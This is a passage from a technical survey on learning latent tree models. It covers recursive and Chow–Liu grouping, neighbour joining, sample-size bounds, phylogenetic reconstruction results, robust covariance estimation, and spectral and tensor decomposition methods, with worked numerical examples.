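1. Variable 1 has neighbours 2 and 3. The value of Φ for 1 and 2 is −0.1335, and three tips always meet at a single node, so recursive grouping connects all three to a new hidden variable, h1. The distance from 3 to h1 is 1.0217 − 0.2231 = 0.7985.
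2. Variable 3 now has neighbours h1 and 4. The distance from 4 to h1 is 1.4271 − 0.2231 = 1.2040, so Φ for 3 and 4 is 0.7985 − 1.2040 = −0.4055. Recursive grouping connects 3, 4 and h1 to a second hidden variable, h2, and the tree is complete.

Here each hidden variable has one of its observed children as its surrogate. If this holds for every hidden variable in the tree and all the observed variables are leaves, the local steps do not need the distances. Choi and colleagues' shortcut, Chow–Liu blind, adds one hidden variable for each interior variable of the spanning tree and connects it to that interior variable and the interior variable's neighbours.

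The variant with inner edge 0.9 breaks this condition. Variable 3 then has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with h1, higher than variable 1's, so it is the surrogate of both hidden variables. The spanning tree becomes a star centred on 3, and the shortcut returns one hidden variable instead of two. Chow–Liu grouping still recovers the correct tree, but its only local step uses all four variables, so it saves no computation.

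### Running times

With m observed variables, recursive grouping computes up to about m³ differences in each round. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the tree's diameter, the number of edges on its longest path. The total time is therefore at most proportional to the diameter times m³.

A hidden Markov model is the worst case because its hidden variables form a long chain. In each round, only the leaves at the two ends of the chain have siblings, so the round can add only two hidden variables. A chain with 80 observed and 78 hidden variables takes 39 rounds, and the running time for such chains grows as m⁴.

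Chow–Liu grouping takes time proportional to

m² log m + |J| · Δ³

The first term is for the spanning tree. In the second, |J| is the number of interior variables in the spanning tree, and Δ is the largest number of neighbours any of them has. *Consistent and Efficient Reconstruction of Latent Tree Models*, a shorter paper by Choi, Tan and colleagues on the same algorithms, identifies the hidden Markov model as the best case for Chow–Liu grouping and the star as the worst. The spanning tree of a latent star is itself a star, so the local problem is as large as the original.

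The longer paper also bounds Δ using properties of the latent tree:

Δ ≤ D^(1 + δu/l)

D is the largest number of neighbours in the latent tree, and u and l are the lengths of its longest and shortest edges. The effective depth δ is the largest number of edges from any hidden variable to its nearest observed variable. For a hidden Markov model with D = 3, δ = 1 and equal edges, the bound is 9. If the edge correlations range from 0.2 to 0.8, the longest edge is 7.2 times the shortest and the bound rises above 8,000, which is uninformative for a model with 80 observed variables. The bound supports a fast running time only when the edges have similar strengths. In other cases, the evidence has to come from measured running times.

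### Running the local steps in parallel

The local steps of Chow–Liu grouping run one after another, because each starts from the tree that the previous step produced. Huang, Niranjan and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable Latent Tree Model and its Application to Health Analytics*, run them in parallel. For each interior variable of the spanning tree, their algorithm builds a small latent tree over that variable and its neighbours, using only the distances between observed variables.

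Neighbouring groups then give different paths between their central variables. In the four-variable example, the group 1, 2, 3 gives the path 1–h1–3, and the group 1, 3, 4 gives 1–h2–3. The merging rule keeps each group's hidden variables next to its central variable, which gives 1–h1–h2–3, and then attaches 2 to h1 and 4 to h2. With exact distances, a group can yield only the hidden variables whose surrogate is its central variable, so no hidden variable appears twice.

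Given enough processors, the time to build the spanning tree grows only as the logarithm of m, and each local step takes time proportional to the cube of its group's size. Huang and colleagues tested the method on hospital records with 1,083 yes-or-no diagnosis variables, and its speed rose almost in proportion to the computing power.

They also extended the information distance to observed variables that are lists of numbers. If the hidden variables have k states, the new distance replaces the determinant of the joint table with the product of the k largest singular values of a matrix of average products. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. This change allows lists of different lengths in one tree. However, if a variable has more than k components, multiplying all of them by a constant changes its distance to every other variable by the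 same amount. A change of units can therefore change the spanning tree and the resulting groups.

### Distances estimated from samples

With real data, the differences in the sibling test are almost never exactly equal, even for true siblings. Errors in the estimated distances are largest for distant pairs. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ and n samples, the typical error is about (1 − ρ²) / (|ρ|√n). With 1,000 samples, that is 0.04 for variables 1 and 2, which have correlation 0.56, and 0.14 for variables 2 and 4, which have correlation 0.21.

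Choi and colleagues make three changes to recursive grouping to deal with these errors:

- They ignore any distance above a threshold τ, so each pair is tested only against variables k that are close to both.
- They place i and j in the same family if the largest and smallest values of Φ differ by less than a second threshold, ε.
- They average each distance to a new hidden variable over several siblings and several choices of k.

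With suitable thresholds, the probability of recovering the correct tree approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. But the right thresholds depend on the unknown tree, and a low τ can also cause mistakes. In the example, τ = 1.3 excludes the distance between 1 and 4, which leaves only variable 2 for comparison when testing variables 1 and 3. With a single value of Φ, the test cannot detect variation, so it would wrongly place 1 and 3 in the same family even with perfect data.

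In their experiments, Choi and colleagues let τ grow with the logarithm of the sample size. They use a version of *k*-means clustering to form families from pairs whose values of Φ vary little, so they don't have to choose ε. They use a separate statistic to choose the number of families.

They also finish every method with a clean-up step, which merges a hidden variable into its neighbour if their estimated correlation is above 0.9. This removes surplus hidden variables and lets neighbour joining place observed variables inside the tree, but it can also remove real hidden variables. In the four-variable example, the true correlation between 3 and h2 is exactly 0.9, so the estimate would exceed the threshold in about half of all samples. In those samples, the step would delete h2 and make variable 3 the parent of variable 4.

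For the symmetric discrete model, the estimate of θ should be the share of samples in which two variables differ, divided by K − 1. The paper's formula omits this division, which makes no difference for binary variables (K = 2) but gives the wrong distance for variables with more than two states.

### Simulations on known trees

Choi and colleagues compared four methods on Gaussian data from three known trees: recursive grouping, neighbour joining, and Chow–Liu grouping with each of these as its local step. The trees were:

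- a double star, with 80 observed variables and 2 hidden ones
- a hidden Markov model, with 80 observed variables and a chain of 78 hidden ones
- a "5-complete" tree, in which every interior variable has five neighbours, with 81 observed variables and 25 hidden ones in two layers

For each tree, they ran 200 trials at each of several sample sizes up to 200,000, drawing every edge correlation at random between 0.2 and 0.8. They counted a tree as recovered only if every hidden variable and every edge was correct. They also computed the Robinson–Foulds metric, which is the number of edge contractions and expansions needed to turn the estimated tree into the true one.

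The double star was the easiest to recover. With only 1,000 samples, recursive grouping found the exact tree in all 200 trials and clearly beat the other methods. On the hidden Markov model, both forms of Chow–Liu grouping did much better than recursive grouping, and neighbour joining did particularly badly.

Choi and colleagues give two reasons why Chow–Liu grouping suits chains. First, three of them had shown earlier that, for a given number of Gaussian variables and samples, the Chow–Liu algorithm is most accurate on a chain and least accurate on a star. The spanning tree of a hidden Markov model is close to a chain, and the spanning tree of a double star is close to a star. Second, the variables in a chain have few neighbours, so each local step is small.

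The 5-complete tree was the hardest to recover exactly, and all four methods had great difficulty with it. Chow–Liu grouping with neighbour joining had the lowest error rate and the closest fit to the true distribution. Chow–Liu grouping with recursive grouping as its local step produced trees that needed the fewest changes to match the true tree.

Choi and colleagues conclude that trees are harder to recover when they have more hidden variables or a greater effective depth. Neither factor explains why the 5-complete tree was harder to recover than the hidden Markov model, which has three times as many hidden variables. The effective depth is 1 in all three trees, including the 5-complete tree, because its root is observed and is a neighbour of every hidden variable in the upper layer.

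Path length is a more likely explanation. If every edge has the average correlation of 0.5, tips of adjacent hidden variables in the hidden Markov model, which are three edges apart, have a correlation of 0.125. To group the lower hidden variables of the 5-complete tree into families, a method has to compare tips that are four edges apart, with a correlation of about 0.06. Tips on opposite sides of the root are six edges apart, with a correlation of about 0.016. With 1,000 samples, the sampling error of a weak correlation is about 0.03, so many of these correlations would be hard to distinguish from noise.

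The average running times, in seconds, were:

| Method | Double star | 5-complete tree | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive grouping | 1.43 | 7.91 | 10.16 |
| Chow–Liu with recursive grouping | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Neighbour joining | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chow–Liu with neighbour joining | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Starting from the spanning tree made recursive grouping about 100 times faster on the hidden Markov model but only about twice as fast on the double star. These speedups agree with the analysis of the best and worst cases, although the edge strengths varied too much for the theoretical bound to be useful.

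The simulations favoured all four methods because no true edge had a correlation above 0.8. The clean-up step, with its threshold of 0.9, would therefore have deleted a real hidden variable only if sampling error had pushed an estimate far above its true value. In real data, edges may have higher correlations. The simulated data also came from exact trees, so the results measure how well the methods handle sampling error but not how they behave when the tree assumption is wrong.

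## How many samples tree recovery needs

Tree recovery needs more samples when correlations are weak, because the typical error of a Gaussian distance estimated from n samples is (1 − ρ²)/(ρ√n), where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.5, an error of 0.1 requires 225 samples. Across a path of four such edges, the correlation falls to 0.0625, and the same accuracy requires about 25,000 samples. For weak correlations, the required number of samples grows as 1/ρ², so each further edge of correlation 0.5 multiplies it by about four.

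Extra variables cost much less. The probability that an estimated distance is off by more than a given amount ε falls exponentially with n. There are about m²/2 distances among m observed variables, and all of them are within ε, except with probability η, if

n ≥ C · log(m²/η) / (ε²ρ²)

where C is a constant and ρ is the weakest correlation that the method uses. With η = 0.05, going from 100 variables to 10,000 only raises the logarithm from 12 to 21. Methods therefore differ mainly in how weak a correlation they have to rely on.

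The hidden variables cause this problem. *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing* (2025) considers polyforests, which are directed graphs with no loops even if one ignores the arrows. When all d variables are observed, the best possible sample size is proportional to log d / c^α, where c measures the strength of the dependence and α depends on the type of data. The formula does not include depth or diameter because a method can compare neighbours directly. In a latent tree, a method may have to infer the middle of the tree from distant tips.

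### Bounds for neighbour joining and the grouping algorithms

Neighbour joining uses every distance, including the longest. *Robustifying Algorithms of Learning Latent Trees with Vector Variables* (Zhang and Tan, 2021) draws on a 1999 result by Kevin Atteson for trees in which every hidden variable has three neighbours. Atteson showed that neighbour joining returns the correct tree if every estimated distance is off by less than half the length of the shortest edge.

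In a balanced binary tree with 1,024 tips, the most distant tips are 20 edges apart. In a hidden Markov model with 1,024 observed variables, the most distant variables are 1,023 edges apart. If the edge correlations are 0.5, the formula above then gives a sample size with more than 600 digits. That many samples would be sufficient, but fewer might be enough. However, Choi and colleagues cite a 2006 proof by Michelle Lacey and Joseph Chang that neighbour joining fails on these chains even if the number of samples grows as a fixed power of m.

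Recursive grouping can ignore long distances. Choi and colleagues prove that if the effective depth stays bounded as m grows, C · log(m/∛η) samples are enough for it to recover the tree with probability 1 − η, given suitable thresholds. The number of samples Chow–Liu grouping needs grows at the same logarithmic rate. Hidden Markov models meet the depth condition because their effective depth is 1, but balanced binary trees don't, because the root gets further from the leaves as the tree grows.

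Zhang and Tan drop this condition and keep track of the quantities that the constant C hides. Let dmin and dmax be the shortest and longest distances between any two variables, hidden ones included, and let L be the number of rounds. For single Gaussian variables, their sample size for recursive grouping is proportional, apart from minor factors, to

(e^(2·dmax) / dmin²) · (9/2)^(2L) · log(m³/η)

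The factor 9/2 comes from errors building up from one layer of hidden variables to the next. In the proof, each round can multiply the error by 4.5, and so the number of samples needed by about 20.

Chow–Liu grouping works in small local steps, which keeps the number of rounds low. But its proof assumes that the estimated spanning tree is correct, so there must be enough samples to identify the observed variable closest to each hidden one. In the four-variable example, h1 is 0.223 from variable 1 and 0.357 from variable 2, so the estimated distances must be accurate to within half the gap of 0.134. If the two variables were equally close, the gap would be zero and the bound on the number of samples would be infinite, even though either choice would lead to the correct latent tree. Zhang and Tan acknowledge that the algorithm can succeed under weaker conditions than their proof assumes.

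The table shows their bounds for four kinds of tree, with ψ = e^(2·dmax).

| Tree | Recursive grouping | Chow–Liu with recursive grouping | Neighbour joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double star | ψ · log(largest number of neighbours) | the same | does not apply |
| Hidden Markov model | ψ · 4.5^diameter | ψ · log(diameter) | ψ · log(diameter) |
| Full tree, three or more children per node | ψ · 4.5^diameter | ψ · diameter | does not apply |
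| Double binary tree | ψ · 4.5^diameter | ψ · 4.5^(diameter/2) | ψ · diameter |

The result for hidden Markov models still depends on the diameter through ψ, although Zhang and Tan describe it as a reduction from exponential to logarithmic dependence on the diameter. The longest distance is at least the diameter times the length of the shortest edge, so ψ grows exponentially with the length of the chain unless the edges get shorter. Shorter edges, however, increase the factor 1/dmin². If all edges are equal, the product of the two factors is smallest when each edge has length 1/diameter. The product is then e² times the diameter squared, or about 46,000 for 80 observed variables. The growth of ψ also explains how the entry for neighbour joining can be consistent with Lacey and Chang's proof.

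Zhang and Tan's result for recursive grouping is harder to reconcile with Choi and colleagues' theorem, in which the sufficient sample size grows logarithmically for the same chains. Both can be true, since each gives only a sufficient sample size, and Zhang and Tan expect that a more careful analysis could improve theirs. Still, recursive grouping did much worse than Chow–Liu grouping in the simulations on hidden Markov models, as one would expect if errors built up over 39 rounds.

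Zhang and Tan also prove a lower bound that applies to every method. On the hardest tree with a given dmax, the sample size must grow at least as fast as log m and as e^(2·dmax/3). The worst-case sample size therefore grows exponentially with the longest distance, but the true rate is unclear. For dmax = 6, the exponential factor is 55 in the lower bound and 163,000 in the upper bounds. The lower bound also doesn't rule out better results for trees whose long paths consist entirely of strong edges.

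### Short quartets

The search for such results began in phylogenetics, where each position in the DNA sequences counts as one sample. In 1999, Péter Erdős, Michael Steel, László Székely and Tandy Warnow showed how to build a tree without using its longest distances. Four subtrees surround each inner edge, and the nearest tip from each of them forms a "short quartet" with the other three. The short quartets from all the inner edges together determine the whole tree.

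In a hidden Markov model, no two members of a short quartet are more than five edges apart, however long the chain. With edge correlations of 0.5, it takes about 100,000 samples to estimate a distance of five edges to within 0.1. Apart from the logarithmic factor, this number is the same for 80 variables as for 8,000.

In other binary trees, the nearest tips can be further away. But if a subtree has no tips near its top, its branches double in number at every level, so with only m variables it must reach a tip within about log₂ m levels. The longest distance in a short quartet is therefore at most about 2 log₂ m edges. If every edge has correlation r, the required sample size grows at most as m to the power 4 log₂(1/r), which is m⁴ for r = 0.5 and about m^1.3 for r = 0.8.

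### Estimating the hidden ancestors

Balanced binary trees are the hard case for short quartets because nodes near the root are far from every tip. In 2001, Steel conjectured that even these trees need only about log m samples if their edges are strong enough. *Reconstruction on Trees* (2009) explains that the proofs rely on inferring the ancestors' sequences and using them to help build the tree. Once the lower part of the tree is known, a method can estimate an ancestor's sequence from the tips below it, then compare ancestors with each other instead of comparing distant tips.

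This works only if the estimates remain good many levels above the tips. An ancestor k levels up has 2ᵏ tips below it, each with correlation rᵏ to the ancestor. Each extra level doubles the number of tips but multiplies the squared correlation of each one by r². If the tips' errors were independent, the strength of the combined evidence would therefore change by a factor of 2r² per level. In reality the tips are also correlated through their more recent ancestors. Taking this into account, the squared correlation between the ancestor and the average of its tips is

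(2r²)ᵏ / (1 + ½ · Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (2r²)ʲ)

If 2r² is above 1, this expression approaches 2 − 1/r² as k grows. For r = 0.8, the limit is 0.44, so the average keeps a correlation of at least 0.66 with the ancestor no matter how many levels separate them. If 2r² is below 1, the expression falls towards zero in proportion to (2r²)ᵏ. The threshold is r of about 0.71, which for a yes-or-no variable means about a 15% chance that the value changes along an edge. With b children per node instead of two, the condition becomes br² > 1.

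The effect on sample size is large. Suppose we want to estimate the distance between the two halves of a balanced Gaussian tree with 1,024 tips to within 0.1. The table compares using one tip from each half with averaging all 512 tips in each half.

| Edge correlation | One tip from each half | Average of each half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 750,000 samples | 930 samples |
| 0.5 | 110 trillion samples | 940 million samples |

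The second figure never rises much above 1,000 at 0.8, however large the tree, but at 0.5 it quadruples each time the number of tips doubles.

The averages require only pairwise information, because the covariance of two averages is the average of the pairwise covariances. *Phase Transition in Distance-Based Phylogeny Reconstruction* (Roch, 2011) used averaging to obtain logarithmic sample sizes from distances alone, where earlier bounds for such methods were polynomial. This result casts some doubt on many biologists' assumption that distances carry much less information about a tree than the full sequences do.

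Elchanan Mossel proved Steel's conjecture for balanced trees in 2004. Daskalakis, Mossel and Roch, in *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice*, extended the proof to all binary trees. If every edge is on the strong side of the threshold, their algorithm needs

c · (log m + log(1/η)) / min(f², s²)

samples, where f is the length of the shortest edge and c depends on how close the weakest edge may come to the threshold. For technical reasons, the proof also assumes that every edge length is a multiple of some fixed step s.

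The algorithm estimates an ancestor's value by repeated majority votes. It takes the majority value among descendants a few levels down, then uses the results as the votes for the next few levels up. A single vote among all the tips gives weak and strong parts of the tree equal weight, and when edge strengths differ, its error rate can approach 50% as the tree grows. Repeated votes keep the error rate below a fixed limit, even if the edge strengths are unknown. In unbalanced trees, the algorithm must also build subtrees that do not overlap. Otherwise the estimates for two ancestors could depend on the same parts of the tree and not be independent given the ancestors.

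Mossel proved that if all edges are weaker than the threshold, the number of samples needed to recover a balanced tree must grow as a power of m. With fewer samples, the data at the tips are almost independent of how the branches are arranged near the root, so no method can recover that part of the tree.

Even with strong edges, log m is the slowest possible growth rate for the number of samples needed. *On the inference of large phylogenies with long branches* (2010) shows this by comparing the number of trees with the number of possible datasets. For example, there are about 8.7 × 10³⁶ binary trees with 30 labelled tips, while n samples of 30 yes-or-no variables can produce 2^(30n) different datasets. With four samples there are fewer possible datasets than trees, so no method could tell all the trees apart. The argument therefore gives a lower bound of five samples, far below the sufficient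 sample sizes above.

Later work extended the logarithmic results to other models and methods. Daskalakis and colleagues cover the Jukes–Cantor model of DNA, in which all changes between bases are equally likely, as long as each edge changes a base with probability below about 22%. The method in *Robust estimation of latent tree graphical models* (Mossel, Roch and Sly, 2011) handles models including Gaussian trees and needs on the order of log² m samples. *Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference* (2015) proves that maximum likelihood also needs only about log m samples when the edges are strong enough. The best earlier bound was exponential in m. Finding the maximum likelihood tree is still NP-hard, however.

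*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) finds a similar advantage in a tree-shaped grammar. Each symbol expands into several symbols at the level below by one of b equally likely rules. A model trained to predict the visible symbols needs about v · b^(L+1) samples to recover all L levels, where v is the number of symbols per level. With ten rules per symbol, each extra level multiplies the samples needed by ten. A model that learns from hidden symbols it has already reconstructed needs fewer samples, because the paths to the remaining hidden symbols are shorter.

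### Corrupted samples

All these results assume the samples are clean, but a few bad entries can ruin an estimated correlation. Suppose two variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and one of 1,000 samples wrongly records both as 60. This sample alone adds 3.6 to the average product, which should lie between −1 and 1.

Zhang and Tan protect the algorithms by changing how each covariance is estimated. They multiply the two variables' values in every sample, discard the products with the largest absolute values, and average the rest. The number discarded equals the assumed number of corruptions, which the analyst has to know in advance. The method tolerates a number of corruptions on the order of √n/log n, where n is the number of clean samples. For 10,000 clean samples, this expression is about 11. The corrupted entries can have any size, depend on one another, and affect different samples for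 different variables.

Zhang and Tan tested the method on a hidden Markov model with a diameter of 80, using between 500 and 20,000 samples and 100 corruptions. Some runs added large random noise, while others replaced entries with values from a second hidden Markov model. The robust version of Chow–Liu grouping came closest to the true tree, and the robust methods made smaller errors than the original methods. The experiment used more corruptions than the √n/log n that the theory suggests, which is only about 14 even for 20,000 samples.

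### Using fewer distances or quartets

For very large problems, even computing all the distances can take too long. A million variables have 500 billion pairs. Devroye and colleagues give an algorithm that looks up only some of the distances:

1. Choose one observed variable as the root and another at random.
2. Look up the distances from both to every other variable.
3. Subtract one distance from the other, as in the sibling test, to find where each variable's branch leaves the path.
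4. Group the variables that leave at the same point, and repeat the process within each group.

The full version uses several random variables at a time and separates branches that leave from the same point. If no variable has more than D neighbours, the algorithm needs on average at most 19 · D · m · log_D(m) distances. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With D = 3, the bound is about one pair in 700 for a million variables. For 1,000 variables it is 360,000 of the 499,500 pairs, so the guaranteed saving is small.

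Using fewer distances does not reduce the number of samples needed. Randomly chosen variables are often far apart, so the sample size still contains the factor e^(2·dmax), where dmax is now the longest distance between observed variables. But errors build up more slowly than in Zhang and Tan's analysis of recursive grouping. After R rounds, an initial error of ε grows to at most (1 + R/2)ε, because each calculation combines distances from the previous round with a fresh distance between observed variables.

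The theorem requires an initial error of at most ℓ / (4(1 + log_D m)). The paper defines ℓ as the shortest distance between observed variables, but the proof works only if ℓ is the length of the shortest edge, which can be much smaller. In the variant of the four-variable example with inner edge 0.9, the observed variables are at least 0.434 apart, while h1 and h2 are 0.105 apart.

*Optimal Phylogenetic Reconstruction from Sampled Quartets* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of data, in which each observation records, sometimes incorrectly, how the tree splits four randomly chosen tips. Its efficient algorithm needs only on the order of m observations to find a tree that agrees with the true one on nearly all quartets. Earlier efficient methods needed about m² log m, even without errors.

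Exact recovery from random quartets needs many more reports, at least on the order of m³. Suppose that a and b are siblings and c branches off one step further up. Swapping b with c changes only the m − 3 quartets that contain all three. With m = 30 tips, a random report has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of distinguishing the two trees. If a method can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, about m log m questions are enough.

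These numbers do not translate directly into sample sizes for measured variables. Arvanitakis and colleagues assume the same error rate for every quartet, but splits estimated from correlations are less reliable when the tips are far apart.

### A close distribution without the exact tree

Some details of a tree are hard to recover because they make little difference to the data. If the edge between h1 and h2 had correlation 0.99, distinguishing the tree from a star would take a large sample, because merging h1 and h2 would change the correlations across the edge by only 1%. Someone who only needs the distribution can ignore the difference.

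*Learning and Testing Latent-Tree Ising Models Efficiently* (Choo, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach for yes-or-no variables whose two values are equally likely. It measures error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If two models have the same tree and agree on every pairwise correlation to within ε, their total variation distance is at most 2m²ε. If the trees differ, the bound is on the order of k · m⁵ · ε, where k is the smaller of the two trees' diameters. An earlier bound grew exponentially with m.

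Estimating the pairwise correlations and finding any tree that roughly matches them is therefore enough. Unlike the results on exact recovery, this method does not need limits on the edge strengths. To reach a total variation distance of ε, it needs on the order of m⁴ · log(m/η) / ε² samples if the tree is known and m¹⁴ · log(m/η) / ε⁶ if it is not. The only earlier efficient method without such limits needed at least m⁸⁹/ε¹⁸ samples.

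With unlimited computing time, about m/ε² samples would be enough, and no method can succeed with fewer, apart from logarithmic factors. For 30 variables and ε = 0.1, that is 3,000 samples, while the efficient method with an unknown tree needs about 5 × 10²⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms in both figures. Choo and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can close this gap.

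## Spectral and tensor methods

The distances used in recursive grouping and neighbour joining suit data in which hidden and observed variables have the same form, either scalar Gaussians or categorical variables with equal numbers of states. Much real data isn't like this. A survey question may have six possible answers while the hidden variable behind it has only two states, and a single node in a tree built from medical records may represent a whole list of test results.

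The determinant distance breaks down in such cases. Suppose a hidden variable has two equally likely states, and two observed variables each take three values, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first state and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in the second. Their joint table is:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Value 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Value 3 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

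Both variables take value 1 in 25% of cases, compared with 16% if they were independent. But the determinant is zero, so the distance is infinite.

The table's singular values keep the information that the determinant loses. Here they are 0.36, 0.18 and 0, and the table's rank is the number of nonzero ones, which is 2. The determinant is, up to sign, the product of all three, so it is 0 whatever the other two values are.

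The rank is 2 because the hidden variable has two states. If each value is coded as a vector with a single 1 in it, the joint table becomes the average product of the two vectors, E[x₁x₂ᵀ], known as the cross-moment matrix. The vectors are independent given the hidden state, so

E[x₁x₂ᵀ] = Σᵣ wᵣ · aᵣbᵣᵀ

where wᵣ is the probability of state r, and aᵣ and bᵣ are the averages of x₁ and x₂ in that state. Each term has rank one, so with k hidden states the sum has rank at most k, however long the vectors are. The same argument covers lists of measurements. The remedy, as in the distance that Huang and colleagues use for lists of numbers, is to multiply only the k largest singular values, which gives 0.36 × 0.18 = 0.065 in the example.

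### The spectral quartet test

Anandkumar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2011), in *Spectral Methods for Learning Multivariate Latent Tree Structure*, use this product, written D below, to find how a tree splits four observed vectors. They assume that the average of each variable is a linear function of its parent, and that the matrices in these functions have rank k. If 1 and 2 hang from one hidden variable, h, and 3 and 4 from another, g, then

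D(1,3) · D(2,4) / ( D(1,2) · D(3,4) ) = ρ²

and swapping 3 with 4 in the numerator changes nothing. The quantity ρ extends the correlation between h and g to vectors, and it is below 1 unless each determines the other. As with single correlations, the largest of the three products therefore marks the true split. The test needs no normalisation, because every product contains each of the four variables once.

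With real data, the inputs are an estimated cross-moment matrix for each pair and an error margin Δ. The test subtracts Δ from every singular value of the two pairs it proposes to group, replacing negative results by zero, and adds Δ to every singular value of the competing pairs. It accepts the split only if the lowered product still exceeds the raised one:

∏ₛ (σₛ(1,2) − Δ)(σₛ(3,4) − Δ) > ∏ₛ (σₛ(1,4) + Δ)(σₛ(2,3) + Δ)

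If no split passes, the test returns no answer. Any answer it returns is correct as long as every true singular value lies within Δ of its estimate.

In the four-variable example with an inner edge of 0.5, where k = 1 and the singular values are the correlations, the test finds the split for margins up to about 0.136. With an inner edge of 0.9, the margin must be below 0.027 for the test to find the split. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so the second tree needs about 25 times as many samples. In a star, where the three products are equal, a correct test never gives an answer.

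### Spectral Recursive Grouping

Spectral Recursive Grouping builds the whole tree from these tests. It starts with every observed variable as a separate subtree, then repeats three steps:

1. Rule out any pair of subtrees for which a quartet test shows that one of them should first join a different subtree.
2. Among the remaining pairs, take the one with the strongest link, measured by the k-th largest singular value between a variable in one subtree and a variable in the other.
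3. Run further tests to decide whether the two roots are siblings, which need a new hidden parent, or whether one is the parent of the other.

The procedure thus allows a merge when the test returns no result, and relies on the second step to keep unreliable long-range pairs out of the early merges. If no permissible pairs remain, it reports failure.

Anandkumar and colleagues prove that it recovers the tree with probability at least 1 − η if the number of samples exceeds

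200 · k² · B · t / g² + 7 · k · M² · t / g, where g = γmin² · (1 − ρmax) / γmax

M bounds the length of the observed vectors, B measures their spread, and t grows with the logarithm of the number of variables divided by η. The most important quantity is γmin. For each hidden variable and any three branches around it, one picks the observed variable from each branch that gives the strongest links, and γmin is the weakest remaining link in the worst case. It replaces effective depth and can shrink exponentially as that depth grows. γmax is the largest singular value between any two observed variables, and ρmax is the largest value of ρ between hidden variables.

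The bound depends on the dimension of the observed vectors only through the logarithm of an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the actual one. But the constants are large. If the four variables of the original example are coded as 1 and −1 with equal probability, and η is 0.05, the bound requires about 1.7 million samples, while estimating all six correlations to within 0.136 takes only about 400.

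### From pairs to triples

Once the shape is known, the parameters remain, and these require triples of variables. Huang and colleagues, whose parallel algorithm also learns parameters, use the average product of three vectors from three branches that meet at a hidden variable h:

E[x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ x₃] = Σᵣ wᵣ · aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ ⊗ cᵣ

The left side is a tensor, a three-dimensional table whose entry (i, j, l) is the average product of the i-th component of x₁, the j-th of x₂ and the l-th of x₃. Each term on the right is a rank-one tensor, built by multiplying the entries of three vectors in the same way. There is one term per hidden state, so splitting the tensor into such terms gives the parameters.

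A theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives a condition under which the split is unique. Put the k vectors aᵣ side by side in a matrix, and let q₁ be the largest number such that every choice of q₁ columns is linearly independent. Define q₂ and q₃ likewise for b and c. The terms are unique, apart from their order and from scaling factors within a term, if

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≥ 2k + 2

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) applies this to latent class models, where the scaling is fixed because probabilities sum to 1. For yes-or-no variables, each q is at most 2, so three of them satisfy the condition only for two hidden states. Three states are too many because the model would have 11 parameters and the table only seven free entries. With five yes-or-no children, one can treat two pairs as four-valued variables. The q values then sum to 4 + 4 + 2 =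 10 for almost all parameter values, which is just enough for four hidden states.

### Whitening and the tensor power method

Kruskal's theorem does not show how to find the terms, and finding them is computationally intractable for tensors in general. *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) describes an efficient method for tensors that come from latent variable models. The method is easiest to follow when all three branches have the same averages, aᵣ = bᵣ = cᵣ. Otherwise, one first uses the cross-moment matrices to convert two of the branches to the scale of the third.

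Let M₂ be the cross-moment matrix and M₃ the tensor. The steps are:

1. Find a matrix W for which WᵀM₂W is the identity matrix. This is whitening.
2. Apply W to each of the three sides of M₃, which gives a smaller tensor T of size k × k × k.
3. Start from any vector v. Multiply T by v along two of its sides, which leaves a vector, rescale that to length 1, and repeat until v stops changing.
4. Compute λ, the result of multiplying T by v along all three sides. Subtract λ · v ⊗ v ⊗ v from T and return to step 3 for the next state.
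5. Undo the whitening. The state has probability 1/λ², and its vector a is the solution of Wᵀa = λv.

Whitening works because it makes the unknown vectors perpendicular. The first step ensures that the products vᵣvᵣᵀ, where vᵣ = √wᵣ · Wᵀaᵣ, sum to the identity matrix. For k vectors in k dimensions, this is possible only if they are perpendicular and have length 1. The new tensor is Σᵣ wᵣ^(−1/2) · vᵣ ⊗ vᵣ ⊗ vᵣ.

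The third step converges quickly to one of these vectors. If v is a mixture of v₁ and v₂, each round squares the ratio of the two amounts and multiplies it by a constant, so a small amount of one vector soon becomes negligible. The corresponding method for matrices only multiplies the ratio by a constant.

Whitening requires the vectors aᵣ to be linearly independent, so there can't be more hidden states than components in each observed vector. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) notes that this is rarely a problem for topic models, where the vocabulary has far more words than there are topics, but severely limits the method for mixtures of Gaussians. *Analyzing Tensor Power Method Dynamics in Overcomplete Regime* (2014) proves that the power method can still converge with more states than components if it starts close enough to a solution.

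### Three words and a hidden topic

Suppose a hidden topic covers 20% of postings. Each of three words appears in a posting with probability 0.6 if the posting is on the topic and 0.1 if it isn't. The analyst sees only how often the words occur together:

| Words present | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.044 |
| A given two, without the third | 0.036 |
| A given one, without the others | 0.084 |
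| None | 0.596 |

For any two words, the probability is 0.08 that both appear, 0.12 that only a given one appears, and 0.68 that neither appears. With presence coded as (1, 0) and absence as (0, 1), M₂ has rows (0.08, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.68). One whitening matrix for M₂ has rows (3.536, −2.121) and (0, 1.414).

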